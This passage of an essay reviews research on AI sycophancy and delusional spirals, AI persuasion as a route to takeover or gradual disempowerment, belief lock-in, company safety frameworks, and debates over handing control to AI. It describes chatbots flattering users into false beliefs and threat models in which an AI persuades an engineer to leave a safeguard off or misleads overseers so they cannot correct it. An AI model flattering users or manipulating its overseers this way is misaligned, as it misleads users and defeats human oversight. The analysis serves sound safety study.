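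Warning the user also helps. In the simulations, a user who knew the chatbot might be sycophantic was much less likely to be misled. If it flattered her most of the time, she noticed and stopped relying on it. But it could still mislead her if half or fewer of its replies were sycophantic, and a chatbot that flattered her using only true statements was harder to detect than one that made things up. Torres came to suspect his chatbot was flattering him but carried on anyway.

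The simulated user has no other source of information and can't look something up, take time to reconsider or ask someone else, any of which might break the loop. Real people can do all three, but they reason less well than the simulated user, and Torres had cut off the people he might have asked. The model shows that good reasoning isn't enough protection, but not how many people are at risk.

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, reach a related result by a different route. If an AI always supplies examples that fit whatever the user proposes, then on average

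E[P(*h* | old and new data)] = P(*h* | old data),

where *h* is any hypothesis and E is the average over many users. The group learns nothing, yet each member grows more certain. Suppose 100 people each think the right answer is 30 percent likely. After a long enough conversation, about 30 of them will be nearly sure of it and about 70 will be nearly sure of something else.

In an experiment based on a well-known puzzle, 557 people saw the numbers 2, 4, 6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers are even. A natural first guess is that the numbers go up by two. GPT-5.1 then gave participants more examples over three rounds. An example like 8, 10, 12 would seem to confirm that guess, while 2, 8, 14 would refute it.

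| How the AI chose its examples | Participants who found the rule | Change in confidence, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To confirm the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Its ordinary behaviour | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The AI did about as badly with no instructions about how to choose examples as it did when told to confirm the person's guess. Every example it was supposed to give obeyed the true rule, so the problem was which examples it chose, as with the truthful flatterer. The task was trivial and took about five minutes, and the AI may have picked tidy sequences for reasons unrelated to pleasing anyone. The result is still good evidence that an assistant can make people surer of a wrong answer without trying to.

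### Cases and rates

Chandra and colleagues cite a count of almost 300 cases of delusional spirals, collected by the Human Line Project, a support and advocacy group. Reporters have linked serious cases to at least 14 deaths. In one well-known case, Allan Brooks became convinced that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. These reports show that such episodes happen and give a good idea of how they unfold. We can't calculate a rate from them, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported or how many of the people involved would have become ill anyway.

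Coincidence could account for many cases of psychosis among chatbot users. Roughly 25 in every 100,000 people develop a psychotic disorder each year. At that rate, about 200,000 of 800 million users would develop one each year even if chatbots had no effect, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot about their new beliefs.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07 percent of the people who used ChatGPT in a given week, or some 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate provides little evidence of how often ChatGPT caused these signs. It is also easy to confuse with the 0.076 percent in the Claude study, which is a share of conversations rather than people and mostly concerns what the AI wrote.

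A company could find out much more by giving a less agreeable model to a random half of its users for several months and comparing how many in each half showed signs of a crisis. With hundreds of millions of users, it could detect even a small difference.

### Being understood by a machine

In the best experiment on longer use, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations about matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. By the end, people with the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family. They also rated their satisfaction with their real social lives at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people with the neutral AI.

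That difference is small, and the researchers didn't find several other effects they looked for. People with the sycophantic AI didn't spend less time with others, feel less understood by them or show less intellectual humility than people with the neutral one. Their mood was no better or worse over the three weeks. The effects weren't concentrated among people with few friends.

Ibrahim and colleagues think people became less satisfied because they felt almost as well understood by the AI as by their friends. People felt better understood by other humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points with the neutral AI but only 0.13 with the sycophantic one. Random assignment supports the claim that the AI lowered satisfaction, but the explanation is less certain because it rests on a correlation between the drop in satisfaction and the narrowing of this gap.

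When 500 other people tried all three styles, 55 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic AI. They said it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they didn't find its advice more useful.

Sharma and colleagues found users who treated Claude as a husband, wife or soulmate, with a name and an anniversary, and kept files of shared memories so that the relationship could continue in the next conversation. In one such group, more than half described the relationship as real rather than as role-play. Among strongly attached users, though, Claude's most common role was as a substitute for a therapist. Strong attachment was associated with more signs of disempowerment, but loneliness could easily lead to both.

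Julian De Freitas and colleagues also found benefits. In their randomised experiments, talking with an AI companion reduced loneliness about as much as talking with another person, and more than watching videos did. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of what ChatGPT users write about flattery, found that many valued the flattery as a form of therapy they could get, while others worried that ChatGPT approved of bad decisions. These are users' own accounts, so they can't show that anyone recovered. Surveys that link frequent personal conversations with AI to anxiety and depression can't show that the conversations are the cause, because anxious people may have more to talk about.

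An AI companion also depends on the company that runs it. In February 2023 the company behind Replika, a companion app, removed erotic role-play, and many users grieved as if a partner's personality had changed overnight. Users could shape the relationship in small ways every day but had no say in whether it continued in the form they cared about.

### People who ask a chatbot what their lives mean

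Joyce came to see her eleven years at the hospital as time spent waiting. People have always asked priests, friends and fortune-tellers how to make sense of their lives, and now they ask AI assistants. Some users in the Claude study took Claude's readings of tarot cards and star charts as guidance on money, medical treatment and raising children. Others said they were prophets, or God. The AI replied with phrases such as "CONFIRMED" and "you're not crazy", and they built more elaborate accounts of their mission on each reply.

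Freire and colleagues call one cause of this "linguistic pareidolia". People perceive a mind behind fluent language, much as they see faces in clouds, and may do so even when they know a program produced the words. ELIZA's users did something similar, though its replies gave them far less reason to. Freire and colleagues also draw on Justin Barrett's argument, from the psychology of religion, that humans detect agents too readily because missing a real predator harmed their ancestors more than fleeing from a bush. A chatbot that talks about a person's destiny strongly encourages this tendency.

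Groups have also formed around such conversations. In 2025 journalists and forum writers described "Spiralism", a loose collection of online communities whose members shared chatbot writings about spirals, recursion and the awakening of AI. Some posted prompts that would get other people's chatbots to write similar things. Nobody has a reliable count of the members, and some were surely playing. The themes may have come partly from the models. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that two copies of Claude Opus 4, left to talk freely to each other, usually drifted towards themes of gratitude and spiritual unity.

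A new belief about the cosmos isn't a delusion just because a chatbot helped form it, and most religions began with claims that outsiders found absurd. But a convert to an established church learns a doctrine that doesn't change to suit her, and other believers may tell her she has misunderstood it. A user alone with a sycophantic assistant can lose the chance to discover that she is wrong, because the assistant changes its interpretation whenever she changes hers.

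It is harder to tell whether the assistant harms her sense of meaning, because she may feel chosen, understood and full of purpose, and score well on any questionnaire about it. The experiments on sycophancy and writing assistants measured confidence, trust and satisfaction. None tested whether people found their lives more meaningful, or whether they still did after talking with somebody who disagreed. Researchers could test both in a trial like the three-week one by asking people at the start and end what makes their lives worthwhile, then having them explain their answers to a friend.

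## Whether the capacity to shape belief is a safety risk in itself, 2023 to 2026

People who pick up a false belief from a chatbot may damage their own lives, but this usually has little effect on their country. Anyone arguing that AI's influence on belief could make humanity lose control over the future has to explain how that influence would lead to a lasting loss of power. Writers have proposed three ways this could happen: an AI could persuade people to give it help or authority, a company or government could use AI to steer the public, or culture could drift away from human interests without anyone steering it.

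### An AI that talks people into helping it

An AI that controls no robots or factories needs people to act for it. It might need an engineer to leave a safeguard switched off, or a minister to sign a contract. Linch argued in December 2026 that superhuman manipulation would be a key ability in many of the earliest and most likely routes to AI takeover.

Linch's definition of persuasion includes changing what people expect others to do, such as making a general believe that all the other generals support a coup. Suppose ten generals oppose a coup, but each would rather join it than oppose it alone. An adviser who told each of them that the rest had agreed could start a coup that all ten still opposed. The lie works only if the generals don't check with each other, so it would be easier for an AI that also handled their messages.

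*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that trusting such an AI will usually be in a person's interest, unlike trusting a salesman. For example, a finance minister whose AI adviser has always been right about tax receipts has little reason to check what it tells him about a bill to regulate AI.

Ministers already depend on human advisers who know more than they do and have their own interests. Generals, for example, may exaggerate threats. Democracies have survived this, mostly because a minister can call in a rival adviser and follow the dispute well enough to judge it. The same protection should work fairly well against a persuasive AI, unless the disputes become too hard for any minister to follow or the rival advisers all consult the same model.

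Linch also now thinks superhuman persuasion is somewhat less likely to arrive before AI fully automates AI research. An AI that could design its own successors might have other ways to gain power, so persuasion would matter less as a first step.

### A company or government that steers a public

The public could also lose control through an AI that obeys its operator. Reach matters more than persuasive skill here, because whoever runs a popular assistant can change what it tells millions of people by editing its instructions. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when users asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation. Governments can steer chatbots by law. Since August 2023, China has required chatbots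 offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values".

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Gradual Disempowerment* why governments might have more reason to shape their citizens' beliefs in future. States have needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave even autocrats a reason to educate them and keep them reasonably content. A state funded by taxes on AI profits would need its citizens much less, and AI would give it far more influence over what they thought.

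Users noticed the change in Grok almost at once, and they could switch to other chatbots. A slight slant would be much harder to notice. Suppose an assistant's answers favor the government on 55 percent of evenly balanced questions instead of 50 percent. Joyce asks it perhaps ten such questions a year and could never tell. But an auditor who asked about 800 would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the slant, and could use a program to ask them all in an afternoon. So outsiders can catch this kind of steering if they are free to test the same version the public uses and publish the results. The public has much less protection where the government also controls the auditors.

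### A culture that nobody steers

Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that people could lose influence without anyone planning it. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people partly because people vote, complain and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without people. The second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been true. AI could remove it by doing the work that people do now, a process Kulveit and colleagues call gradual disempowerment.

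For culture, they borrow the idea from the study of evolution that beliefs, customs and styles compete to spread from person to person. Some, such as recipes and ways of settling quarrels, spread because they help the people who adopt them. Others spread by exploiting human weaknesses, much as parasites do. Both kinds have needed human hosts, so a belief that ruined its community tended to disappear with it. Once AI systems can write, choose and pass on ideas, a harmful belief might no longer need a healthy human community to survive.

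People would have good reasons to let this happen. AI can offer patience and affection that other people often can't, and avoiding it would become difficult once most entertainment and conversation passed through it. People might eventually need an AI to take part in some areas of culture, as most people need a lawyer to use the courts. AI could also produce new harms faster than people learned to recognise them, although societies do learn to resist such harms, as they slowly did with spam.

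Kulveit and colleagues treat Sydney as an early example of a piece of culture that spread partly because machines reproduce it easily. Sydney was a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the stories ended up in the data that later models learned from. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in a model from another company.

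In the milder outcome they describe, human culture thrives but loses its influence. They compare this to many Indigenous cultures in North America, which now have better tools for making and sharing their art but little influence over the states around them. In the worst outcome, AI systems compete over culture in ways people can't follow and use people as a resource in that competition. The economy and the state might not correct this, because companies that profited from replacing people could use their wealth to shape both opinion and policy.

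The Sydney case supports a weaker claim. Sydney spread because people found it fascinating, and companies then changed their products to suppress it, so humans were still deciding what survived. The old protection was also never very good, since communities have kept up slavery and religious wars for centuries without dying out. The worst outcome requires AI systems that make culture for one another and act on it with hardly any human audience, which is a much bigger change than people reading stories written by AI.

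*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios in general, noting that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress. AI has kept improving since 2025, but these scenarios require progress to continue for as long as the drift takes.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that handing over decisions to AI is not enough to disempower people permanently. People may keep the right to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. They are permanently disempowered only when they have no realistic way to regain control. AI could bring this about by shaping people's beliefs so that they see no reason to use these powers, even if they still have them.

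### Power that rests on shared stories

The historian Yuval Noah Harari brought a related claim to a wide audience in April 2023, when he argued in *The Economist* that AI had "hacked the operating system of human civilisation", by which he meant language. In his account, millions of strangers can cooperate only because they believe the same stories, and money, nations and human rights exist only because people tell stories and write laws. A machine that handles language better than most people could therefore gain power over institutions without having a body or feelings. In *Nexus* (2024), he added that AI differs from the printing press because a press can't write a book or decide which books to print.

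Institutions depend only partly on shared belief. A tenant who stops believing in private property will still face eviction. The officers who evict her do obey because they believe in the state, as Harari could answer, but each officer also expects the others to obey, and telling one of them a better story won't change that expectation.

A story also has to be shared before it gives anyone power. The sycophantic assistants that Sharma and colleagues studied told each user a version that suited them. If this became normal, a country could have millions of private stories, and people would find it hard to agree on any common aim. They would lose some control over their future without the AI gaining it.

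### Beliefs that circulate between people and AI

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) expect people's views to converge instead. AI models learn from what people write, people learn from the models, and later models learn from those people. Someone who consults an assistant takes its answer as an independent second opinion, though it may partly reflect what she and other users already thought. If it does, she counts the same evidence twice. Qiu and colleagues argue that this could lead to lock-in, where a belief becomes very hard to revise even when it is false.

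Their model has one AI and *N* − 1 users, all trying to estimate the same number, such as the average pay of a payroll clerk. In each round every user makes a rough measurement of her own and combines it with the AI's latest estimate, which the AI has built from the users' estimates. The AI's trust in each user is λ₁, and each user's trust in the AI is λ₂. A trust of 1 means treating the other's belief as equal to one's own, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of the weight it claims. Confidence that the users pass to the AI comes back to them multiplied by

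(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂.

With 100 users and a trust of 0.09 in both directions, multiplying the number of users by the trust in each direction gives 0.81. The echo fades, and new measurements lead everyone to the right answer. At a trust of 0.11 the product is 1.21, so the echo grows with each round. It grows exponentially while new measurements add evidence at a steady rate, so the early errors are never corrected. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group always reaches the truth if the product is 1 or less, and never does if it is higher.

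"Never" is less alarming than it sounds, because the theorem doesn't establish how wrong the group will be. If the 100 users start with decent measurements, they may become certain of a figure that is wrong by only a few pounds. The threshold is very low for an assistant with 100 million users only if the weight the AI gives each user doesn't shrink as users are added. If the AI instead averages their beliefs, so that all the users together count for as much as one person, then λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), the product shrinks to λ₂, and lock-in requires people to trust the AI more than they trust themselves. Some of Claude's users seem to trust it that much, but the model can't show how common they are. It also leaves out conversations between users, although Joyce could ask a clerk at another hospital what she earns.

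Qiu and colleagues also simulated a population with 100 copies of a small OpenAI model. Each copy started with an opinion from a Reddit forum, for example on whether population decline is good for future generations. It then consulted an "authority" that had no knowledge beyond the group's own opinions. On all four topics, the group's opinions clustered near one extreme. This shows how convergence might look, but it is weak evidence about people because the same model played everyone, it followed instructions about how far to trust the authority, and no new facts entered the simulation.

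Their real-world data come from WildChat, a collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT models over a year. The researchers measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. If the loop exists, variety should fall over time, and the trend should turn downwards when a model trained on newer human data replaces an older one.

The results were mixed. Variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downwards at all three version changes the researchers could test. When they followed the heaviest users individually, all six measures pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues say they don't know why the drops occurred and call the evidence early.

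The measure also records which topics people raise, not what they believe about them. Knowing that two people both asked about abortion, or that one asked about abortion and the other about taxes, doesn't show whether they share political views. A company with its own chatbot could run a far better test by randomly giving some users a model that had learned less from recent conversations, then surveying users' opinions.

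### Whether the capacity itself is the hazard

The best reason to treat the capacity to shape belief as a hazard in itself is that an AI with this capacity could prevent the correction of any failure, including its own. A society can live with faulty bridges and bad medicines because inspectors, journalists and voters notice the faults and insist on fixing them, but such an AI could change what those people believe. Linch similarly argues that, even without a takeover, people who believe false things will manage the arrival of superhuman AI worse and may settle into preferences they would have dropped after better reflection.

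Suppose three officials review an AI system separately, and each has a 20 percent chance of missing a dangerous flaw. All three will miss it only 0.8 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if they all prepare with the same assistant, and its summary leads them to the same judgement, with a 20 percent chance of being wrong, then all three are 25 times as likely to miss the flaw, even though each official's own chance of missing it is still 20 percent.

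But people also want AI to be able to change minds. Tutors need this ability, and so do doctors whose patients won't take their pills. The chatbots that weakened belief in conspiracy theories used the same ability as the chatbots that promoted the theories. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, argue that AI could also help citizens change one another's minds. A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members because it needs trained staff to run the discussion. AI could summarise and translate thousands of contributions and help people say what they mean, while citizens would still make the decisions.

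The harm from persuasive skill also depends on who uses it and how many people they reach. Unlike instructions for making a deadly virus, a persuasive argument mostly isn't dangerous in one person's hands, because listeners can ignore it and opponents can answer it.

Restricting persuasive AI could also restrict speech. Somebody would have to decide which influence is illegitimate, a question philosophers disagree about, and a government would be tempted to restrict its critics first. A limit on how persuasive an AI may be would also restrict the most persuasive arguments first, whether or not they were true. Rules against particular methods, such as lying or posing as a human, carry less of this risk.

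These objections show that persuasion isn't much like a weapon, but it can still endanger oversight. A skill that is useful in most conversations can also keep the people who are supposed to catch mistakes from catching them. It seems reasonable to closely monitor AI systems' ability to persuade, but to restrict it only where the methods are deceptive or where many people, or a few powerful ones, depend on a single system.

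### How companies and laws classify it

AI developers disagree about whether persuasive ability should be among the capabilities that can stop a model's release. OpenAI tracked persuasion under its Preparedness Framework, its plan for handling dangerous capabilities, from December 2023 until April 2025. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. Anthropic has a similar document, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation, and a voluntary code of practice helps makers of the most powerful general-purpose models meet their other duties under the Act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence for governments.

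| Text | What it assesses | Threshold | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2023 | How persuasive a model's content is compared with human work | "High" if it matches world-class experts; "critical" if it could get almost anyone to act against their own interest | No release if still "high" after safeguards; no further development if still "critical" |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion no longer tracked | None | Rules on model behaviour and political campaigning; investigations of misuse |
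| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Ability to change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings | Systematic and substantial change that could reasonably add harm on a severe scale | A safety review before release |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Persuasion not tracked | None | Rules on how people may use Claude and how Claude should behave |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulative or deceptive techniques in an AI system | Materially distorts behaviour and causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm | A ban, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover |
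| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Whether a model could help to manipulate large populations or important decision-makers | Each company sets its own | The company must reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | Published research | None | Nothing directly |

In one test, OpenAI compared its models' arguments with those people had posted on a Reddit debating forum. Models from early 2025 did better than roughly 80 to 90 percent of the human writers, and OpenAI rated them "medium". Later AI systems beat champion debaters and professional canvassers in written conversation. On a plain reading of the 2023 threshold, these systems would have counted as "high", and OpenAI could not have released a model with that rating unless safeguards lowered it. No catastrophe followed, which suggests that the threshold measured skill rather than danger.

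The framework that replaced it covers risks of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The harm must also be immediate or impossible to remedy. Cultural drift, a slow change in what people believe, will therefore rarely qualify.

Influence can be a problem even below that level. Ten days after publishing the new framework, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter people so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. Some testers had felt that something was off, but OpenAI did not specifically test for sycophancy before release.

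Google DeepMind's threshold is better in one respect, because it covers harm as well as skill. But it is vague, since the company has to judge what counts as "severe". In 2026 its researchers described trials with about 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India, on health, finance and public policy. A model's success in one subject did not reliably predict its success in another, and the number of manipulative tactics it used did not reliably predict whether it changed minds. If these findings hold, no single score can measure how manipulative a model is.

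In its 2024 policy, Anthropic acknowledged the risk but said researchers did not yet understand persuasion well enough for firm commitments. The company relies more on the document that sets out Claude's intended character. The 2026 version tells Claude not to bypass people's rational agency, and says that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, that is a warning sign. This resembles the endorsement test, except that the AI applies it to itself, and outsiders can't easily check whether it does so correctly.

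Article 5 of the EU AI Act has banned harmful manipulation by AI since February 2025. The ban fits a toy that pressures children into dangerous stunts much better than it fits a model with a slight political slant, which may not significantly harm any one person. The EU's code of practice is broader and requires signatories to always assess four risks, including harmful manipulation. Meta refused to sign the code, but OpenAI signed it and so must assess this risk in Europe, even though its own framework no longer tracks it.

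The *International AI Safety Report 2026* classifies deliberate influence as misuse and the gradual weakening of people's autonomy as a risk to society. The companies' frameworks and the EU rules mostly apply to one model or product at a time, so a culture could gradually change a great deal even if every product in it met them.

### How experts rate the loss of human agency

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 AI specialists to rate 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025. One risk was loss of human agency and autonomy. Its definition covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control, which could leave people feeling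 disempowered or mentally weaker.

The experts did not place this among the five most severe risks, so its average severity was at most 3.44 out of 5, the lowest score among those five. They put its chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 at roughly 5 to 10 percent, assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or something comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy.

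The experts were more worried about "dangerous capabilities", estimating a 21.5 percent chance of catastrophe on present trends and 12 percent with precautions. That category includes hacking and weapons development as well as persuasion, so the figures don't isolate the risk from persuasion. When the experts each named up to three top concerns, about 22 percent chose disinformation and influence at scale, and nearly as many chose the loss of a shared reality. Loss of agency was not among the five most common choices.

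One expert put the chance of catastrophe from loss of agency at 10 percent, or 5 percent with precautions, reasoning that inexpensive controls seldom address gradual disempowerment or the lock-in of values. Another feared that people would come to depend on millions of interacting AI agents and then could not "just turn it off" when something went wrong.

These percentages are opinions and may well be too high. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do. The five-year limit could instead lower the estimate for loss of agency, since a culture may take decades to drift. Saeri and colleagues also recognise that a catastrophic attack is easier to picture than a catastrophic slow change. The study is better evidence that specialists take the loss of agency seriously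 than that its probability is near 5 or 10 percent.

### Safeguards and the evidence for them

The experts expected practical precautions to lower the average severity of each risk by at most about half a point on the five-point scale. They didn't rate particular safeguards, and the evidence for these varies a good deal.

Harari wants the law to require AI systems to identify themselves. Such a rule would do little to stop persuasion, because people in the experiments changed their minds even when they knew they were talking to an AI. It would help more against fake crowds. A thousand accounts praising a new law can make it look popular, but not if each post is labeled as written by a program.

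There is better evidence for instructing models to stick to accurate information, which made chatbots that promoted conspiracy theories much less persuasive. But an assistant can still choose which facts to mention, and anyone running an open model can remove the instruction.

Outside auditors could detect that sort of selection by asking the same questions in many forms and checking what the answers leave out. After the Grok incident, xAI began publishing the chatbot's prompts. This would expose another crude edit to the prompts, but not a slant that a company built into the model through training. Auditors therefore need to test the finished product and retest it after each update.

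Independent advice should protect important decisions. One of the three officials in the earlier example could review the system without AI, and another could use a model from a different company. This follows the engineering principle that backups shouldn't share a weakness. But nobody has shown how well independent advice works against persuasion, and models from different companies may share errors because they are trained on much of the same text.

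Enríquez and colleagues propose using AI to strengthen public judgement as well as protect it. They cite good evidence that people who take part in organised deliberation learn facts, move towards more considered positions and become less hostile to opponents. However, much of this evidence comes from forums run by people. AI summaries tend to underrepresent minority views, and AI may flatter people instead of challenging them, particularly if a company judges the tool by user satisfaction.

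In the lock-in model, one possible technical remedy is to lower λ₁. A company could give less weight to opinions that its own assistant helped to form, or keep a large body of human writing from before people used such assistants. This would weaken the feedback loop, but an assistant that ignored recent opinion would also miss real changes of mind. Qiu and colleagues suggest that researchers outside the companies could test remedies with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's replies for a random group of users.

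Researchers have the least to offer against cultural drift. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure how much influence people still have, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Sienicki and Sienicki's conditions suggest the more modest aim of preserving the ability to return to earlier ways of doing things. A hospital can do this by employing two clerks who can still run the payroll without the software. It is much harder to say what a society should preserve in order to recover an earlier way of thinking, or who would remember to ask for it.

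## Transhumanist and humanist answers, and the dispute over handing control to AI

People could lose control of their culture without deciding to give it up. Many writers think people should choose deliberately, but they disagree about what to choose. Transhumanists want people to use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Humanists want human beings, their dignity and their judgement to stay at the centre of value and authority.

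The biologist Julian Huxley helped to launch both the humanist and transhumanist movements. He presided over the 1952 congress in Amsterdam that founded an international union of humanists, and in 1957 he wrote the essay that popularised the word "transhumanism". He hoped for "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and saw no conflict between the two movements. There was little conflict while the only way to get a better mind was to improve a human one, but it became serious once engineers could hope to build a better mind from scratch.

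### Enhancing people so that they keep up

Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor, made the best-known case for merging with machines in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He predicted that people would connect their brains to computers and become vastly more intelligent by 2045. Elon Musk co-founded the company Neuralink in 2016 partly to build such a connection. In January 2024 a paralysed man received its first implant, which he used to move a cursor on a screen. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Musk expects superintelligence to leave people "like pet Labradors", but backs brain enhancement to give people an advantage.

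Supporters of human enhancement argue that a minister who can't follow the reasoning of a much cleverer AI adviser has to take it on trust. Limits on AI would keep the gap between them small, but only while every country respected those limits. Enhancement would let the minister check the argument himself, whatever other countries did. Supporters also see enhancement as a continuation of what people have always done, since writing changed how people remember and reason without taking control away from those who can read.

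But the biological part of an enhanced person may stay slow. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people's choices and actions convey only about 10 bits of information per second, however much their senses take in. They doubted that a faster connection to the brain would change this. Kurzweil himself expected the artificial part of a person's thinking to far outweigh the biological part in the end. Similarly, chess players who teamed up with engines eventually had little to add. The enhanced minister might therefore rely on the device's analysis without understanding the argument himself.

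### Welcoming successors

Successionists don't think people need to keep up with AI. Moravec expressed an early version of this view when he compared robots to grown children, and it still has supporters. In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Teslo (2026) quotes the essayist Ginevra Lily Davis's claim that "man evolved to mine the silicon". She also quotes Musk, who thinks humanity would have succeeded as a "biological bootloader" if it sent superintelligence out to the stars. A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing left to do. Teslo thinks few people hold this view, though she has overheard some of them in San Francisco.

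The philosopher Derek Shiller argued in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) that humans should engineer their own extinction to make room for artificial beings. He started from the premise that people have a strong moral reason to make the future much better if they can do so with a fairly small sacrifice. He reasoned that engineers might one day give artificial beings whatever traits they chose, including the capacity for lives far better than human ones, and that the planet's resources would then do more good if they went to those beings.

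Shiller's argument is hard to dismiss for anyone who believes that happiness matters equally wherever it occurs. But it works only if the artificial beings can feel something, and nobody has a reliable test for that. If they felt nothing, people would have given up everything for machines that can't be happy. Shiller also lets the interests of beings who may never exist outweigh the wishes of existing people. And people could presumably share the universe with happy machines, since it has plenty of room.

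### Handing direction to a benevolent AI

Advocates of a handover want people to survive and live well but would give an AI authority over society's direction. The blogger Scott Alexander defends the idea in *Against Against Handover* (2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: ‘Handoverism’*, lists five versions, called "Kemalist AI", "President Claude", "Parliament of Angels", "Night Watchman" and "God". In political theory, a night-watchman state only protects people from violence, theft and fraud. The AI in the "God" version would direct everything.

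Alexander's condition for that version is that people first build a godlike AI and determine "to our own satisfaction" that it is fully aligned, meaning that it really has the aims they intended. He would then rather let it choose a direction for itself and humanity, asking it only to arrange the world "as you see fit". Teslo thinks Alexander prefers this version, though she isn't certain she has understood him.

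It is hard to disagree with him on these terms, because a perfectly wise and benevolent ruler who saw that people needed to govern themselves would hand power back. The disagreement is mostly about whether anyone could know that an AI was that wise and benevolent, and whether it is enough for people to live under good decisions they didn't make.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario from July 2026, contains a more detailed plan. The forecasters present it as a recommendation and call it "the least bad plan we currently know of". Alexander, who wrote parts of it, sets out the main steps in *Introducing Plan A* (2026):

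1. The United States and China agree to track AI chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips.
2. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI ability at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the greatest human experts.
3. These AIs spend years in sealed data centres working out how to make AI trustworthy, while AIs from other companies and countries watch them and report anything suspicious to people.
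4. When people are very certain that the AIs are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, they hand over what Alexander calls the "sovereignty layer" of government.

People would keep control of the "policy layer", which covers day-to-day decisions, so a president could still raise taxes. But if someone attempted a coup and tried to launch nuclear missiles, the AI controlling the missiles would refuse.

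Alexander's main reason for the last step is that people are dangerous too. Arms treaties collapse, and a country that had hidden 1.5 percent of its chips might build a decisive weapon after a decade or more. If that is right, people can't stay at step 3 forever. The relevant comparison is then between a well-tested AI and whoever controls the missiles in 2040, who may be much worse than the average voter.

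Delay is meant to allow time for a considered choice. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, said in Axios' *First look* (2026) that delay would give society "more time to prepare". In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, he also hoped to keep unprecedented power from ending up in a few hands. Yet Alexander's step 4 would give a single kind of system control of the world's most dangerous weapons, and experts might become sure of that system only shortly before the transfer, leaving most people little time to understand what they were giving up.

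### Humanist answers

Secular humanists place authority in human reason rather than in a higher being, so a superintelligent ruler would be awkward for them. Humanists International, the successor to the union that Huxley helped to found, adopted a declaration on AI in Luxembourg in 2025. It says that AI can help people achieve more, but that it must not displace human judgement, and that humans should continue to make the decisions that deeply affect people's lives.

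The Catholic Church reaches a similar conclusion from a very different starting point. Pope Francis told the leaders of the G7 countries in June 2024 that humanity would face a future without hope if people lost the ability to make decisions about their own lives. In January 2025 two Vatican offices published *Antiqua et Nova*, a note on artificial and human intelligence. It bases a person's worth on having been created by God, not on skill or achievement. On this view a machine can't take away anyone's dignity by outperforming them, so Anders's friend T. had no reason to be ashamed of his hands. The note also warns against treating AI as a substitute for God. Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland, made a simpler religious argument in an interview that Mills quotes. He said God gave dominion over the earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

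Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence" in November 2025. He wanted very capable systems that work on particular problems within set limits, instead of one system with unlimited scope and a lot of independence. In September 2026 Microsoft followed this with a draft code of conduct for its models. The draft ranks human control above capability and finishing a task. A model would have to accept shutdown and fail at a task rather than get around a rule.

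Suleyman's limits would reduce the danger from a machine that disobeys more than the danger from one that changes what people want. A superintelligence that only diagnoses cancer has few opportunities to change anyone's outlook, but another of Suleyman's examples is a companion for everyone who wants one. Such a companion could obey every shutdown command and still influence its user's values more than her friends do.

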